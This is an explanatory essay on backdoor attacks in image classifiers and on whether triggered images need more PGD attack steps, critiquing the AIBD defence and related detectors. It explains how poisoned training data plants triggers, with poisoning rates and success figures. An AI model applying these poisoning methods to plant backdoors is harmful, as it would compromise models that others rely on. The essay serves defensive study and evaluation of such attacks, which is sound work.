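# How backdoor triggers change adversarial attacks, and what this shows about how backdoors work

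## Backdoors, adversarial attacks and the counting of attack steps

A backdoor, or trojan, in an image classifier is a behaviour that an attacker has deliberately trained into it. The classifier gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise works normally. In *BadNets*, an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

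An adversarial attack also makes the model give a wrong answer, but the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the pixels of a single image, by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the answer changes. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by saying that an adversarial change works on one image and fails on others, whereas a trigger sends arbitrary images to the attacker's class because the attacker has prepared the model for it. This distinction is slightly too sharp, since Gu and colleagues already mention universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool an untampered model on many different images. It remains true that only the backdoor attack requires preparing the model. More recently, several groups have run adversarial attacks on models that already contain a backdoor, and some have counted the steps the attack needs.

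### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor through the training data. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, frog and so on), each 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker picks 10% of them at random, stamps a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to a single target class, such as "airplane". Someone then trains a network on the whole set in the ordinary way.

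Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions agree with the labels. In a stamped picture of a frog, only the white square supports the label "airplane". Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, also point out that when images of one class carry different labels, the network can tell them apart only by the planted pattern. After the poisoning, the label "airplane" covers 5,000 real airplanes and about 4,500 stamped pictures of other things, which gives the network many examples from which to learn the square. Most of the real airplanes have no square and keep their correct label, so the network learns to answer "airplane" when the square is present but can still recognize airplanes without it.

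Gu and colleagues instead added stamped copies to the training set and kept the originals. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a trigger of one bright pixel and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored network failed to give the planted answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, so an owner who tested it only on clean images would see nothing wrong.

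Ten per cent is a high poisoning rate. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model with around 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 clean ones, and it worked more than 90% of the time. Low rates are less reliable elsewhere. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied a newer type of network that splits an image into patches and processes them together. Some of their models trained with 1% poisoned data gave the attacker's chosen answer on only about 40 to 70% of triggered images.

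Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their original class. This is also called recovered accuracy. ASR and robust accuracy can add up to less than 100%, because the model may assign a triggered image of a frog to a third class, such as ship. A fall in ASR therefore does not prove that the model has gone back to classifying triggered images correctly.

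### The triggers that recur

The stamped patch is called BadNets, after the paper by Gu and colleagues. TrojanNN also uses a patch, but according to Wang and colleagues, the attacker computes its pattern to activate particular neurons in the network as strongly as possible.

Other triggers cover the whole image. Blended lays a second picture faintly over the first. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon. At a blend ratio of 0.1, for example, every pixel would be nine parts photograph and one part cartoon. SIG adds a sinusoidal signal, which looks like soft vertical stripes. On traffic signs, Barni and colleagues ran six waves across the width of the picture, with brightness swings of up to 20 levels. They added the stripes only to images of the target class and left every label correct, which makes this a clean-label attack. Attacks that change the labels are called dirty-label attacks.

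WaNet warps an image slightly, moving its pixels along a small, smooth field without recolouring them. In the experiments of *WaNet* (2021), people were poor at spotting the warp, which networks detected extremely well. However, some of the networks had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. BPP quantises an image's colours, rounding them to a coarser set of levels.

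SSBA and Input-Aware use a different trigger pattern for each image. Wu and colleagues classify the SSBA patterns as invisible and spread over the whole image, and the Input-Aware patterns as visible and local. They also classify attacks by what the attacker must control. BadNets, Blended, SIG and SSBA require access only to the training data, while TrojanNN, WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP also require control of the training process.

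### Projected gradient descent

The altered image that comes out of a successful adversarial attack is an adversarial example. The attack that matters most here is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Starting from an image x, it repeats one update:

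xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The loss L increases as the network gives the label y less probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value of each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so a value moves by the full step size α whether its gradient is large or small. The projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original image by more than the budget ε back within that limit.

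This form of the attack is untargeted. The update moves the image away from class y without favouring any other class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a destination class and lowers its loss by replacing y with that class and changing the plus sign before α to a minus.

The backdoored model classifies a frog with the trigger as an airplane. The attack has to push the image away from that prediction, so y must be "airplane". *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes y from the poisoned training set, where the triggered frog already has the target label. If y were "frog", the attack would push the image even further from the frog class, and the prediction might never change.

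The step count is the number of updates before the predicted class first changes. Yin and colleagues start from the unaltered image, while Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the perturbation budget. The random start makes counts noisier because the image has already changed slightly before the first step.

### What a step count measures

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and papers write step sizes and budgets as fractions of 255. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. Suppose the step size is 1/255. A colour value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves one level per step and reaches the limit after eight. The ninth step would take it to nine levels, and the projection puts it back at eight. A larger step size only brings the limit forward:

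| Steps taken in one direction | Largest change at step size 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| 4 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 8 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 12 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

Once the values have reached the limit, the perturbation cannot grow, but it can still turn. Where the gradient has changed sign, a value walks back, and at 1/255 per step it needs sixteen steps to get from eight levels above its original to eight levels below. (Real gradients waver, so some pixels still have room left at step eight.)

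This makes the step count an unreliable measure of distance. At a step size of 1/255, an image that flips on step 3 has changed by at most three levels at any pixel. An image that flips on step 12 has changed by at most eight, because the perturbation is capped there, and the attack spent the last four steps mostly rearranging the perturbation. Twelve steps therefore don't cover four times the distance of three, and two papers with different step sizes can report different counts for the same image and model.

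An attack can still improve by rearranging its changes to the image after it has taken enough steps to use up its budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, so four steps in one direction would use up the budget. Yet when they lengthened the attack from 7 steps to 20, the accuracy of a network they had trained to resist such attacks fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. Karayalçin and colleagues, also with a budget of 8/255, ran 5 steps from clean images and 15 from triggered ones.

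The budget also limits how much PGD can alter the trigger. Eight levels out of 255 barely dim a white square, so a successful attack on a patch-triggered image changes how the network responds but leaves the patch visible.

### Scores, activations and directions

A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The results are called the layer's activations. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

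The logit margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If an image gets 9 for airplane, 4 for frog and 1 for ship, its margin is 5, and the prediction flips when an attack pushes that margin below zero. Differences between confident predictions are easier to see in margins than in probabilities. In a model with only two classes, a probability of 99% corresponds to a margin of about 4.6 and a probability of 99.99% to about 9.2. Both predictions look close to certain, but an attack must reduce the margin by twice as much to flip the second.

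Logits belong to the end of the computation. To follow the trigger further back, one can treat the activations at a layer as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Adding a trigger to an image moves the point, and so does an adversarial attack. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such movements. For movements u and v it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

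cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 1 with (6, 8) and −1 with (−3, −4). In a space with many dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity close to zero. The standard vision transformer that Karayalçin and colleagues examined has 768 activations per patch at each layer. With that many dimensions, the value for two random directions is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so −0.5 would be hard to explain by chance.

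Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the shifts. If a trigger shifts the activations by ten units and an attack shifts them back by one unit along the same line, the cosine is −1, even though nine tenths of the trigger's shift remains.

That gap matters because Yin and colleagues found that, on backdoored models, triggered images tend to need more PGD steps than clean ones before they change class. The extra steps might cancel the trigger's effect inside the network, or they might leave that effect in place and add evidence for another class until it outweighs the target class. The prediction flips in both cases, and the step count could be equally high, so a high count alone doesn't show which one happened.

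## The experiment that counted attack steps on triggered and clean images

Yin and colleagues wanted a way to find the poisoned images in a training set. They trained backdoored models, attacked the training images with PGD, and recorded how many steps it took to change each image's predicted class.

They planted six backdoors in CIFAR-10: BadNets, Blended, SIG, WaNet, TrojanNN and Input-Aware (they call the last two Trojan and Dynamic). Each backdoor used 10% of the training images, and they trained one ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, for each. They left out data augmentation, the random flips and crops that people usually apply to training images, because it would have weakened the backdoors. The networks classified about 86 to 87% of clean test images correctly, and the backdoors worked on at least 98% of triggered ones.

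The attack used a step size of 1/255. Yin and colleagues call the class to which an image changes its adversarial label.

### More steps, and often a return to the original class

Under all six backdoors, attacks tended to take more steps on triggered images than on clean ones. The gap was larger for Input-Aware, TrojanNN and WaNet than for BadNets and Blended. The step-count histogram for WaNet extends past 20 steps, while several of the others end at 12.

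Yin and colleagues conclude that the stronger the backdoor, the more attack steps its triggered images take. Their ASR figures don't support that ordering if strength means how reliably the backdoor works. Blended, WaNet and TrojanNN all reached 100%, yet Blended is in the group with the smaller gap between triggered and clean images, so something else about these triggers must explain the difference. Yin and colleagues suggest the gap exists because triggered images are easy examples for a model that has tied the trigger closely to the target class.

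The second finding is that, under every backdoor, at least 40% of the triggered images that changed class went to their original class. An untargeted attack could move a triggered frog into any of the nine classes other than "airplane", so a random choice among them would pick "frog" about 11% of the time. The authors speculate that a successful attack lets the image escape the neurons that respond to the trigger. But up to 60% of these images could still have ended up in a third class. Clean images can't serve as a comparison, because a successful attack on a correctly classified frog always moves it out of the frog class.

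The result for SIG is puzzling, because Barni and colleagues designed it as a clean-label attack. A striped airplane labelled "airplane" is already in its original class, so an attack that changes the prediction can only move it to a wrong one. For 40% of striped images to return to their original class, many of them must show something other than airplanes. Either Yin and colleagues relabelled striped images of other classes, which would make this a dirty-label version of SIG, or they took the striped images for this measurement from outside the poisoned training set. They do not say which. (A clean-label version at 10% would also have needed 5,000 airplanes, which is every airplane in the training set.)

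They also plotted the network's internal features with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together where possible. Before the attack, the triggered images formed a separate cluster. Afterwards, they were spread out according to their original classes. This is consistent with the attack removing the trigger's effect inside the network, but it is weak evidence. For the network to classify an image as a frog, the features close to the output have to resemble those of frogs, whether or not some trace of the trigger remains. t-SNE also distorts distances, so the map can't be used to measure how much of the trigger's shift remains.

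### The missing perturbation budget

Yin and colleagues give the step size but not the perturbation budget or the maximum number of steps. After 20 steps, each colour value in an image could therefore have changed by up to 20 levels, or by at most eight if they used the common budget of 8/255.

The budget also determines whether the attack could have erased the trigger from the image. A change of eight levels would leave most of a 20-level stripe like those of Barni and colleagues in place, but a change of 20 levels could cancel it entirely. A striped frog image might then return to the frog class because the attack had removed its stripes.

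The paper also does not report whether any images never changed class, or how the experiment handled such images. Any fixed attack budget could leave some images in their original class, and these would have neither a step count nor an adversarial label.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

The histograms for triggered and clean images overlap too much for a defender to separate them by discarding every training image above a certain number of steps. Most triggered images have high counts, but some change class after only a few steps, and some clean images take as many steps as triggered ones. The typical count also differs between backdoors, so a cut-off chosen for WaNet would miss many BadNets images. Yin and colleagues rejected a fixed threshold for both reasons.

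Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset*, had found a similar overlap with a different measure. They overwrote a randomly placed patch of each training image with a pattern computed from the gradient. They then used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how far the model's output probabilities moved. They perturbed each image once and did not count steps. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets or Blended, again on a ResNet-18, the outputs for most triggered images moved less than those for clean images.

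Because of the overlap, Pu and colleagues used these scores only to pick a small set of images that were very probably clean. They trained the model to misclassify those images while it kept learning from the rest, and repeated this until the model had a strong backdoor and little other ability. They then treated as clean every training image that this model misclassified.

Their result makes it less likely that the gap is an artefact of counting PGD steps, since they took no repeated steps and had no cap to reach. But it adds few new conditions. Both groups used the same dataset and network and measured images on which the model had trained, and two of the six backdoors recur.

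### From step counts to a defence

Yin and colleagues turned their two findings into a defence called Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense (AIBD). The defender first trains an ordinary model on the whole poisoned dataset, which gives the model the backdoor. They then run PGD on every training image and record the image's step count k and adversarial label.

The next step widens the gap between the groups by weighting each count:

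score = k · (1 − sigmoid(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one value for each colour channel of each pixel, so g presumably means its overall size, though the paper does not specify this. The sigmoid function turns 0 into 0.5 and large positive numbers into values close to 1. An image with almost no gradient therefore keeps about half its step count, and an image with a large gradient keeps very little.

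For example, suppose a triggered image takes 12 steps and has a gradient of size 0.1, while a clean image takes 6 steps and has a gradient of size 2. Their scores are about 5.7 and 0.7, so the triggered image has twice the steps but about eight times the score. The weighting widens the gap because triggered images usually have smaller gradients.

It also means that we can learn little about step counts alone from the defence's detection rates. The gradient is typically small for images that the model classifies with great confidence, and confidence can be used to find many poisoned images without an adversarial attack. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, an older defence that flags training images with unusually low loss caught 90.9% of the poisoned images. AIBD caught 98.35%, but they report no figure for ranking by step count without the gradient.

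The defender now sorts the images by score and has to decide how many to treat as poisoned. The true poisoning rate is unknown, so the procedure tries several proportions q:

1. Take the 20% of images with the highest scores as suspects. The authors start there because poisoning rates are usually lower.
2. Replace the label of every suspect with its adversarial label.
3. Retrain the model on the whole set with these new labels.
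4. If its clean accuracy is close to that of the original backdoored model, stop. Otherwise lower q by two percentage points and repeat, down to 2%.

If q is too high, many clean images get new labels and accuracy falls, while if it is too low, poisoned images keep the target label and the backdoor remains. The defender can't test for the backdoor without knowing the trigger, so they choose the largest q at which accuracy is stable. With a true poisoning rate of 10%, Yin and colleagues found that accuracy stabilized once q fell to about 10%, and that ASR rose when q was lower. The difference in accuracy appears within five epochs (passes through the training data), so the defender loses little time on a bad q. Measuring clean accuracy requires some images whose labels the defender trusts.

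The relabelling depends on the second finding. A triggered frog image labelled "airplane" often gets the label "frog" back. But a clean image among the suspects gets a wrong label if the model classified it correctly, because the adversarial label is always a class other than the one the model predicted.

### What the defence achieved on CIFAR-10

Averaged over the six backdoors, ASR fell from 99.73% in undefended models to 0.33% in models trained with AIBD, and clean accuracy fell from about 86.8% to 85.0%. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs tested with a different network, ASR fell from 99.62% to 0.08% with almost no loss of accuracy.

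These figures don't confirm that triggered images return to their original class, because the defence works almost as well with random labels. When Yin and colleagues gave the suspected images random labels instead of adversarial ones, average ASR was 1.26% and accuracy 83.24%, against 0.33% and 84.99%. For SIG and WaNet, random labels gave a slightly lower ASR than adversarial labels. So most of the protection comes from finding the poisoned images and removing their target label. Restoring the right label adds 1.75 points of accuracy.

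The paper gives detection rates for five of the six backdoors, leaving out WaNet. On average, AIBD flagged 98.35% of poisoned images (true positives) and 1.35% of clean images (false positives). The true-positive rate was highest for Input-Aware, at 99.62%, and lowest for BadNets, at 96.66%, which agrees with the sizes of the gaps in the histograms.

A false-positive rate of 1.35% sounds negligible, but clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. The table applies the two average rates to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at several poisoning rates:

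| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,918 | 608 | 89% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2,459 | 641 | 79% |
| 1% | 500 | 492 | 668 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 49 | 674 | 7% |

About one in nine flagged images is clean at 10% poisoning, but most are clean at 1%, even though the detector distinguishes triggered images from clean ones equally well at both rates.

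The table is calculated from detection rates that the authors measured on models with 10% poisoning. It probably overstates how well the method works at low poisoning rates, because a backdoor learned from fewer examples may be harder to detect. The procedure also always flags at least 2% of the dataset. On CIFAR-10 that is 1,000 images, so if only 500 are poisoned, at least 500 of the flagged images must be clean.

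Yin and colleagues tested the full defence at poisoning rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. ASR after the defence was clearly higher at 1% than at 5% or 10%, though no higher than 15%, the top of the chart. They attribute this to so few poisoned images having less influence on the model, which makes them harder to tell from clean ones. The result worsened slightly again at 20%. Because q also starts at 20%, every clean image among the first suspects then takes the place of a poisoned one, and lowering q can only leave more poisoned images behind.

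### An independent test of the defence

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested some of the defences, including AIBD. Their results on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, were very different from the original ones. Averaged over several networks and backdoors, models trained with AIBD classified only 2.8 to 3.6% of clean images correctly. Undefended models classified between 52% and 91% correctly, depending on the network and the backdoor.

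The attack success rate was close to zero at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, then rose to 17.4% at 5% and 23.1% at 20%. The low values don't count as a success, because the network misclassified 97% of images and the defence was meant to preserve its ability to classify them correctly.

Even when the training data contained no poison, accuracy fell to 3.6%, compared with the 87.26% that Yin and colleagues had reported on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Mislabelling at most a fifth of the images would hardly cause such a large drop by itself, so the settings may not have suited the new dataset. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings from its original code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Some AIBD runs failed to finish within ten hours. The test is a good reason to doubt that AIBD works outside the conditions in which it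 was developed. It has much less bearing on the two findings behind the defence, because Abad and colleagues did not count attack steps or check which classes the attacked images ended up in.

No other group appears to have repeated the step counts on the same backdoors. Karayalçin and colleagues later attacked triggered images on vision transformers, but they did so to study what the attack does inside the network.

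No one appears to have published a backdoor designed to defeat AIBD, either. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defences they surveyed consider an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and plans around it. Yin and colleagues tested only standard backdoors. Pu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their own defence and report an ASR of nearly zero for all of them. But those attacks were designed for earlier defences, so they reveal little about an attacker who deliberately makes triggered images easy to perturb.

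### Controls the experiment lacked

Yin and colleagues compared the step counts for triggered and clean images on a backdoored model. The two groups differ in more than the presence of a working backdoor, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences.

A frog with stripes across it, or with a cartoon laid faintly over it, might be harder to attack on any network, even one without a backdoor. Running PGD on the same triggered images with a clean model would test this. That model would classify the striped frog as a frog, so the attack would have to push it away from "frog" instead of "airplane". If striped frogs still needed more steps than plain frogs, the stripes would explain part of the gap. The experiments already included a ResNet-18 trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, used to test how the defence behaves without an attack, so this control would have required only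 another round of PGD.

The images also came from the training set. A network trained without augmentation sees exactly the same pictures in every epoch and can memorise individual ones. It may have learned that a particular stamped frog is an "airplane", as well as that the stamp means "airplane". Using held-out images would rule out memorisation, because the network has never seen labels for them. It would also match how the model is attacked in use, when the attacker adds the trigger to new pictures. The high ASR on test images shows that the backdoor works on new pictures, but whether attacks on them also take extra steps would have to be measured separately. A defender screening a training set doesn't need that measurement.

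The most important missing control is for the logit margin, the difference between the predicted class's logit and the next highest. If triggered images typically have larger margins than clean ones, attacks on them would be expected to take more steps. A test could pair each triggered image with a clean image that has the same margin and preferably the same predicted class. Matching the class would help because the model places nearly all triggered images in the target class, while the clean images are spread over all ten, and some classes may be harder to leave than others. If the gap in step counts disappeared in the matched pairs, the model's high confidence in triggered images would be enough to explain it. If triggered images still took longer, the trigger would have to be making the attack harder in some way that the margin does not capture.

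## Why a triggered image can take more steps

An attack could take more steps on a triggered image because the logit margin is larger or because each step lowers the margin by less. The attack might also make little progress until it has cancelled some internal response to the trigger, and then finish quickly. A short calculation shows that all three explanations can produce the same step count.

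### How many steps it takes to close a margin

Write m for an image's logit margin and gᵢ for the rate at which m changes with the i-th colour value. If an attack changes each value by a small amount δᵢ, the margin changes by roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. PGD can move each value by at most the step size α. To lower the margin as fast as possible, it should move every value by the full α, downwards where gᵢ is positive and upwards where gᵢ is negative. Each value then contributes −α|gᵢ|, so the whole step lowers the margin by α · s, where

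s = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|

This sum is the L1 norm of the margin's gradient, and it measures how steeply the margin falls around the image. Dividing the margin by the drop per step gives the step count:

k ≈ m / (α · s)

The attack in *DeepFool* (2015) uses the same idea. It treats the classifier as linear near the image and calculates the distance to the decision boundary. DeepFool measures that distance in a straight line. The L1 norm appears here because PGD instead limits each colour value separately. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the corresponding rule for the loss, and its experiments suggest that this first-order term outweighs the others in practice. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the error in one step grows with the square of the step size.

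The slope s can change a lot over many steps, so the formula only estimates the number of steps from the starting point. The true count is the number of steps it takes for the drops along the path to add up to m.

The images in the table below are invented. The step size is 1/255 and the budget is 16/255, so no colour value reaches its limit within nine steps.

| Invented image | Starting margin | Starting slope s | Margin removed per step | Steps forecast | Steps taken | Margin left after eight steps |
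|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 510 | 2 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Triggered, larger margin | 18 | 510 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Triggered, flatter slope | 6 | 170 | 0.67 | 9 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Triggered, internal feature | 6 | 64 | 0.25 eight times, then 4 | 24 | 9 | 4 |

All the triggered images flip on step nine, so an experiment that records only the step count, like that of Yin and colleagues, can't distinguish them. The starting margin and slope would identify the first two. The last would stand out because it flips much earlier than forecast, after eight steps that had almost no effect.

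### Why a small loss gradient does not slow PGD

PGD uses only the sign of the loss gradient to change the image, so a smaller gradient doesn't make its steps smaller. This is a problem for the explanation by Yin and colleagues, who regard triggered images as easy examples for the model. They argue that such images have small loss gradients, so the attack needs more steps to accumulate a large enough change.

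The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shows what the sign function discards. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where z stands for a logit, p for a probability, y for the class the attack is pushing away from, and the sum runs over all the other classes. With only two classes this simplifies to −(1 − p_y) times the gradient of the margin. The factor 1 − p_y is about 0.0025 at a margin of 6 and about 0.000000015 at a margin of 18. For the same slope, the loss gradient is therefore some 160,000 times smaller at the larger margin. PGD still moves every colour value by 1/255, in the same direction.

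A small loss gradient can thus accompany a high step count without causing it, because a large margin or a flat slope can make the gradient small and would also lengthen the attack. With more than two classes, the gradients for different rival classes may also push some pixels in different directions. A step then lowers the margin by less than α · s, and the formula underestimates the number of steps.

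The argument fails when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the pixel. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model that was supposed to resist attacks. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective, though it changes no prediction. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in models trained on images of ballots with no defence, so an ordinary backdoored classifier could have them too.

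Partial rounding is a more plausible cause of the high step counts that Yin and colleagues recorded than complete rounding to zero. They started from the unaltered image, so if every gradient entry were zero, the image would never move and would have no step count. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. The term that lowers the predicted class's own score then disappears, leaving only the terms that raise its rivals. The invented image with a margin of 18 is in this range, so it might need more than nine steps.

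An experimenter can avoid the problem by attacking the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest rival logit minus the logit of class y, which is the margin with its sign reversed. It involves no exponentials, so it is much less prone to such rounding (*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, 2025). If the gap in step counts shrank under this loss, part of the gap would be a numerical artefact.

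### Do triggered images have larger margins?

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) argue in *MM-BD* that backdoored models should have large margins because they overfit the trigger. The trigger is nearly identical in every poisoned image, whereas real birds differ in species, angle and lighting. In their account, overfitting to this repeated pattern produces abnormally large activations that raise the target class's logit, and it also lowers the logits of all the other classes.

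This second effect appeared in an experiment on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model with "deer" as its target class. A search for an input that made the "deer" logit as high as possible also left the other logits much lower than the same search did on a clean model, even though lowering them was not part of the search objective.

Their detector looks for a class whose largest achievable margin is far above the other classes'. On CIFAR-100, it found all ten backdoored models for each of four triggers, but only six of ten for a faint chessboard pattern. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) improves this detector by using some clean images.

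These results concern the largest margin that any input can reach. The search for that input starts from random noise and may end at something that looks nothing like a photograph. An image of a frog with the trigger added could still have an ordinary margin, even in a model where some unnatural input has a very large one.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also give an argument based on a simple linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the model classifies every training image with a margin of at least 5. On a clean image of a frog, the "frog" logit must be at least 5 higher than the "airplane" logit. Once the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label to "airplane", the "airplane" logit must be at least 5 higher than the "frog" logit. The trigger therefore has to shift the difference between the two logits by at least 10.

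This shows that the trigger has a strong effect, but the triggered frog needs a margin of only 5, the same as the clean one. The slope of a two-class linear model is also the same everywhere, so by the linear argument both images would need the same number of steps. Any additional margin would have to come from the overfitting.

Learning the trigger early would give that overfitting more time to develop. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margins of images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network learns the trigger in the first few epochs, the margins of poisoned images widen for longer than those of clean images that it learns late. The older defence that looks for low loss works, which is evidence that the network fits poisoned images unusually easily.

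However, in Yin and colleagues' comparison, that defence caught more of the poisoned images for BadNets (94.8%) than for TrojanNN (88.4%), although TrojanNN had the larger gap in step counts. If easy fitting fully explained the gap, the defence should have caught more for TrojanNN. The comparison is loose, because the defence may measure the loss at an earlier point in training than the attack, but it suggests that something other than confidence also affects the step count.

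### Backdoor training as robustness training

The slope may be flatter around triggered images because of how the attacker trains the model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, make this argument for text classifiers, where the trigger is a word such as "cf". They compare backdoor training with adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on the worst small changes an attacker could make to each input. In simplified form, the two procedures minimise:

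- Backdoor training: loss on clean texts + λ · loss on (text + trigger, target class)
- Adversarial training: loss on clean inputs + λ · worst loss on (input + small change, true class)

Here λ sets the weight of the second term. The two look similar if we treat the trigger as the data point and the rest of the text as the change. The attacker wants the trigger to determine the model's output whatever text surrounds it, so training includes changes as large as an entire review. Yang and colleagues conclude that backdoor training makes the trigger highly robust.

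One test used a model trained to classify any Amazon review containing "cf" as positive. When "cf" was inserted into 20,000 sequences of 200 random words, the model classified more than 99.5% of them as positive.

For images, the same reasoning suggests that a backdoored model learns to ignore the frog whenever the white square is present. Changing the frog's pixels would then barely change the margin, so s would be smaller and the attack would take more steps.

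The analogy is seriously limited, though, because adversarial training searches for the worst change to each input, while backdoor training shows the trigger alongside ordinary texts or pictures. The two match only if the backdoor works on every possible input, because then the worst case is as good as the average. A trigger that works on random words, or on every frog in the dataset, could still fail on an image perturbed by PGD. PGD can also alter the trigger itself, whereas inserting words around "cf" leaves it intact.

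The defence that Yang and colleagues built on this idea measures probabilities, so its results can't distinguish a shallow slope from a large margin. It adds a specially adjusted rare word to each text and flags the text if the probability of the target class barely falls. Suppose the word lowers the margin by 2 in every text. In a two-class model, a clean text with a margin of 3 would fall from 95% to 73%, while a triggered text with a margin of 10 would stay above 99.9%. The triggered text would look far more robust even though the word lowered both margins by the same amount.

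In *NCCR*, an unfinished preprint, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) measured how much random noise changes the outputs of a network's neurons. They gave a network a backdoor triggered by a 5-by-5 white square and compared 1,000 test images with and without the square. With noise of up to eight brightness levels, the outputs changed less for triggered images, as expected if the slope is flatter, but the differences were tiny. With noise strong enough to destroy the whole picture, including the square, the outputs changed more for triggered images.

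Random noise is a poor substitute for PGD because the effects of its changes mostly cancel out, while PGD's changes all push the margin the same way. On an image with 3,072 colour values, random changes of the same size can have an effect up to about 55 times smaller. Pu, Song and Wang also claim that faint Blended triggers make images less robust than clean ones, whereas Yin and colleagues found that attacks on Blended images took more steps. The preprint gives no small-noise measurements for Blended, and a trigger that random noise easily disrupts may behave differently under PGD. The margin does change steeply around some backdoored images, so backdoor training doesn't necessarily make triggered images robust.

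### When the attack cannot erase the trigger

A budget of 8/255 leaves a white square visible but can erase some fainter triggers. Wang, Xiang and colleagues used a chessboard trigger that raises every other pixel by three levels, so PGD could erase it in three steps of 1/255. Another of their triggers raises a single pixel by 75 levels, and at least 67 of those would remain. Their patches replace a 3-by-3 square, which is only 27 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

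PGD can therefore use almost the whole picture to counter a patch inside the network. If it does this by weakening the neurons that respond to the patch, the result could be the slow start and sudden finish of the last invented image. Suppose these neurons respond with a strength of 10, and any strength above 1 makes the later layers produce almost the full score for "airplane". Reducing the strength from 10 to 1 would hardly change the margin, but reducing it from 1 to 0 would remove most of it. The first reduction must still change the margin slightly, because PGD follows the margin's gradient, which wouldn't lead it to weaken these neurons if doing so had no effect on the margin.

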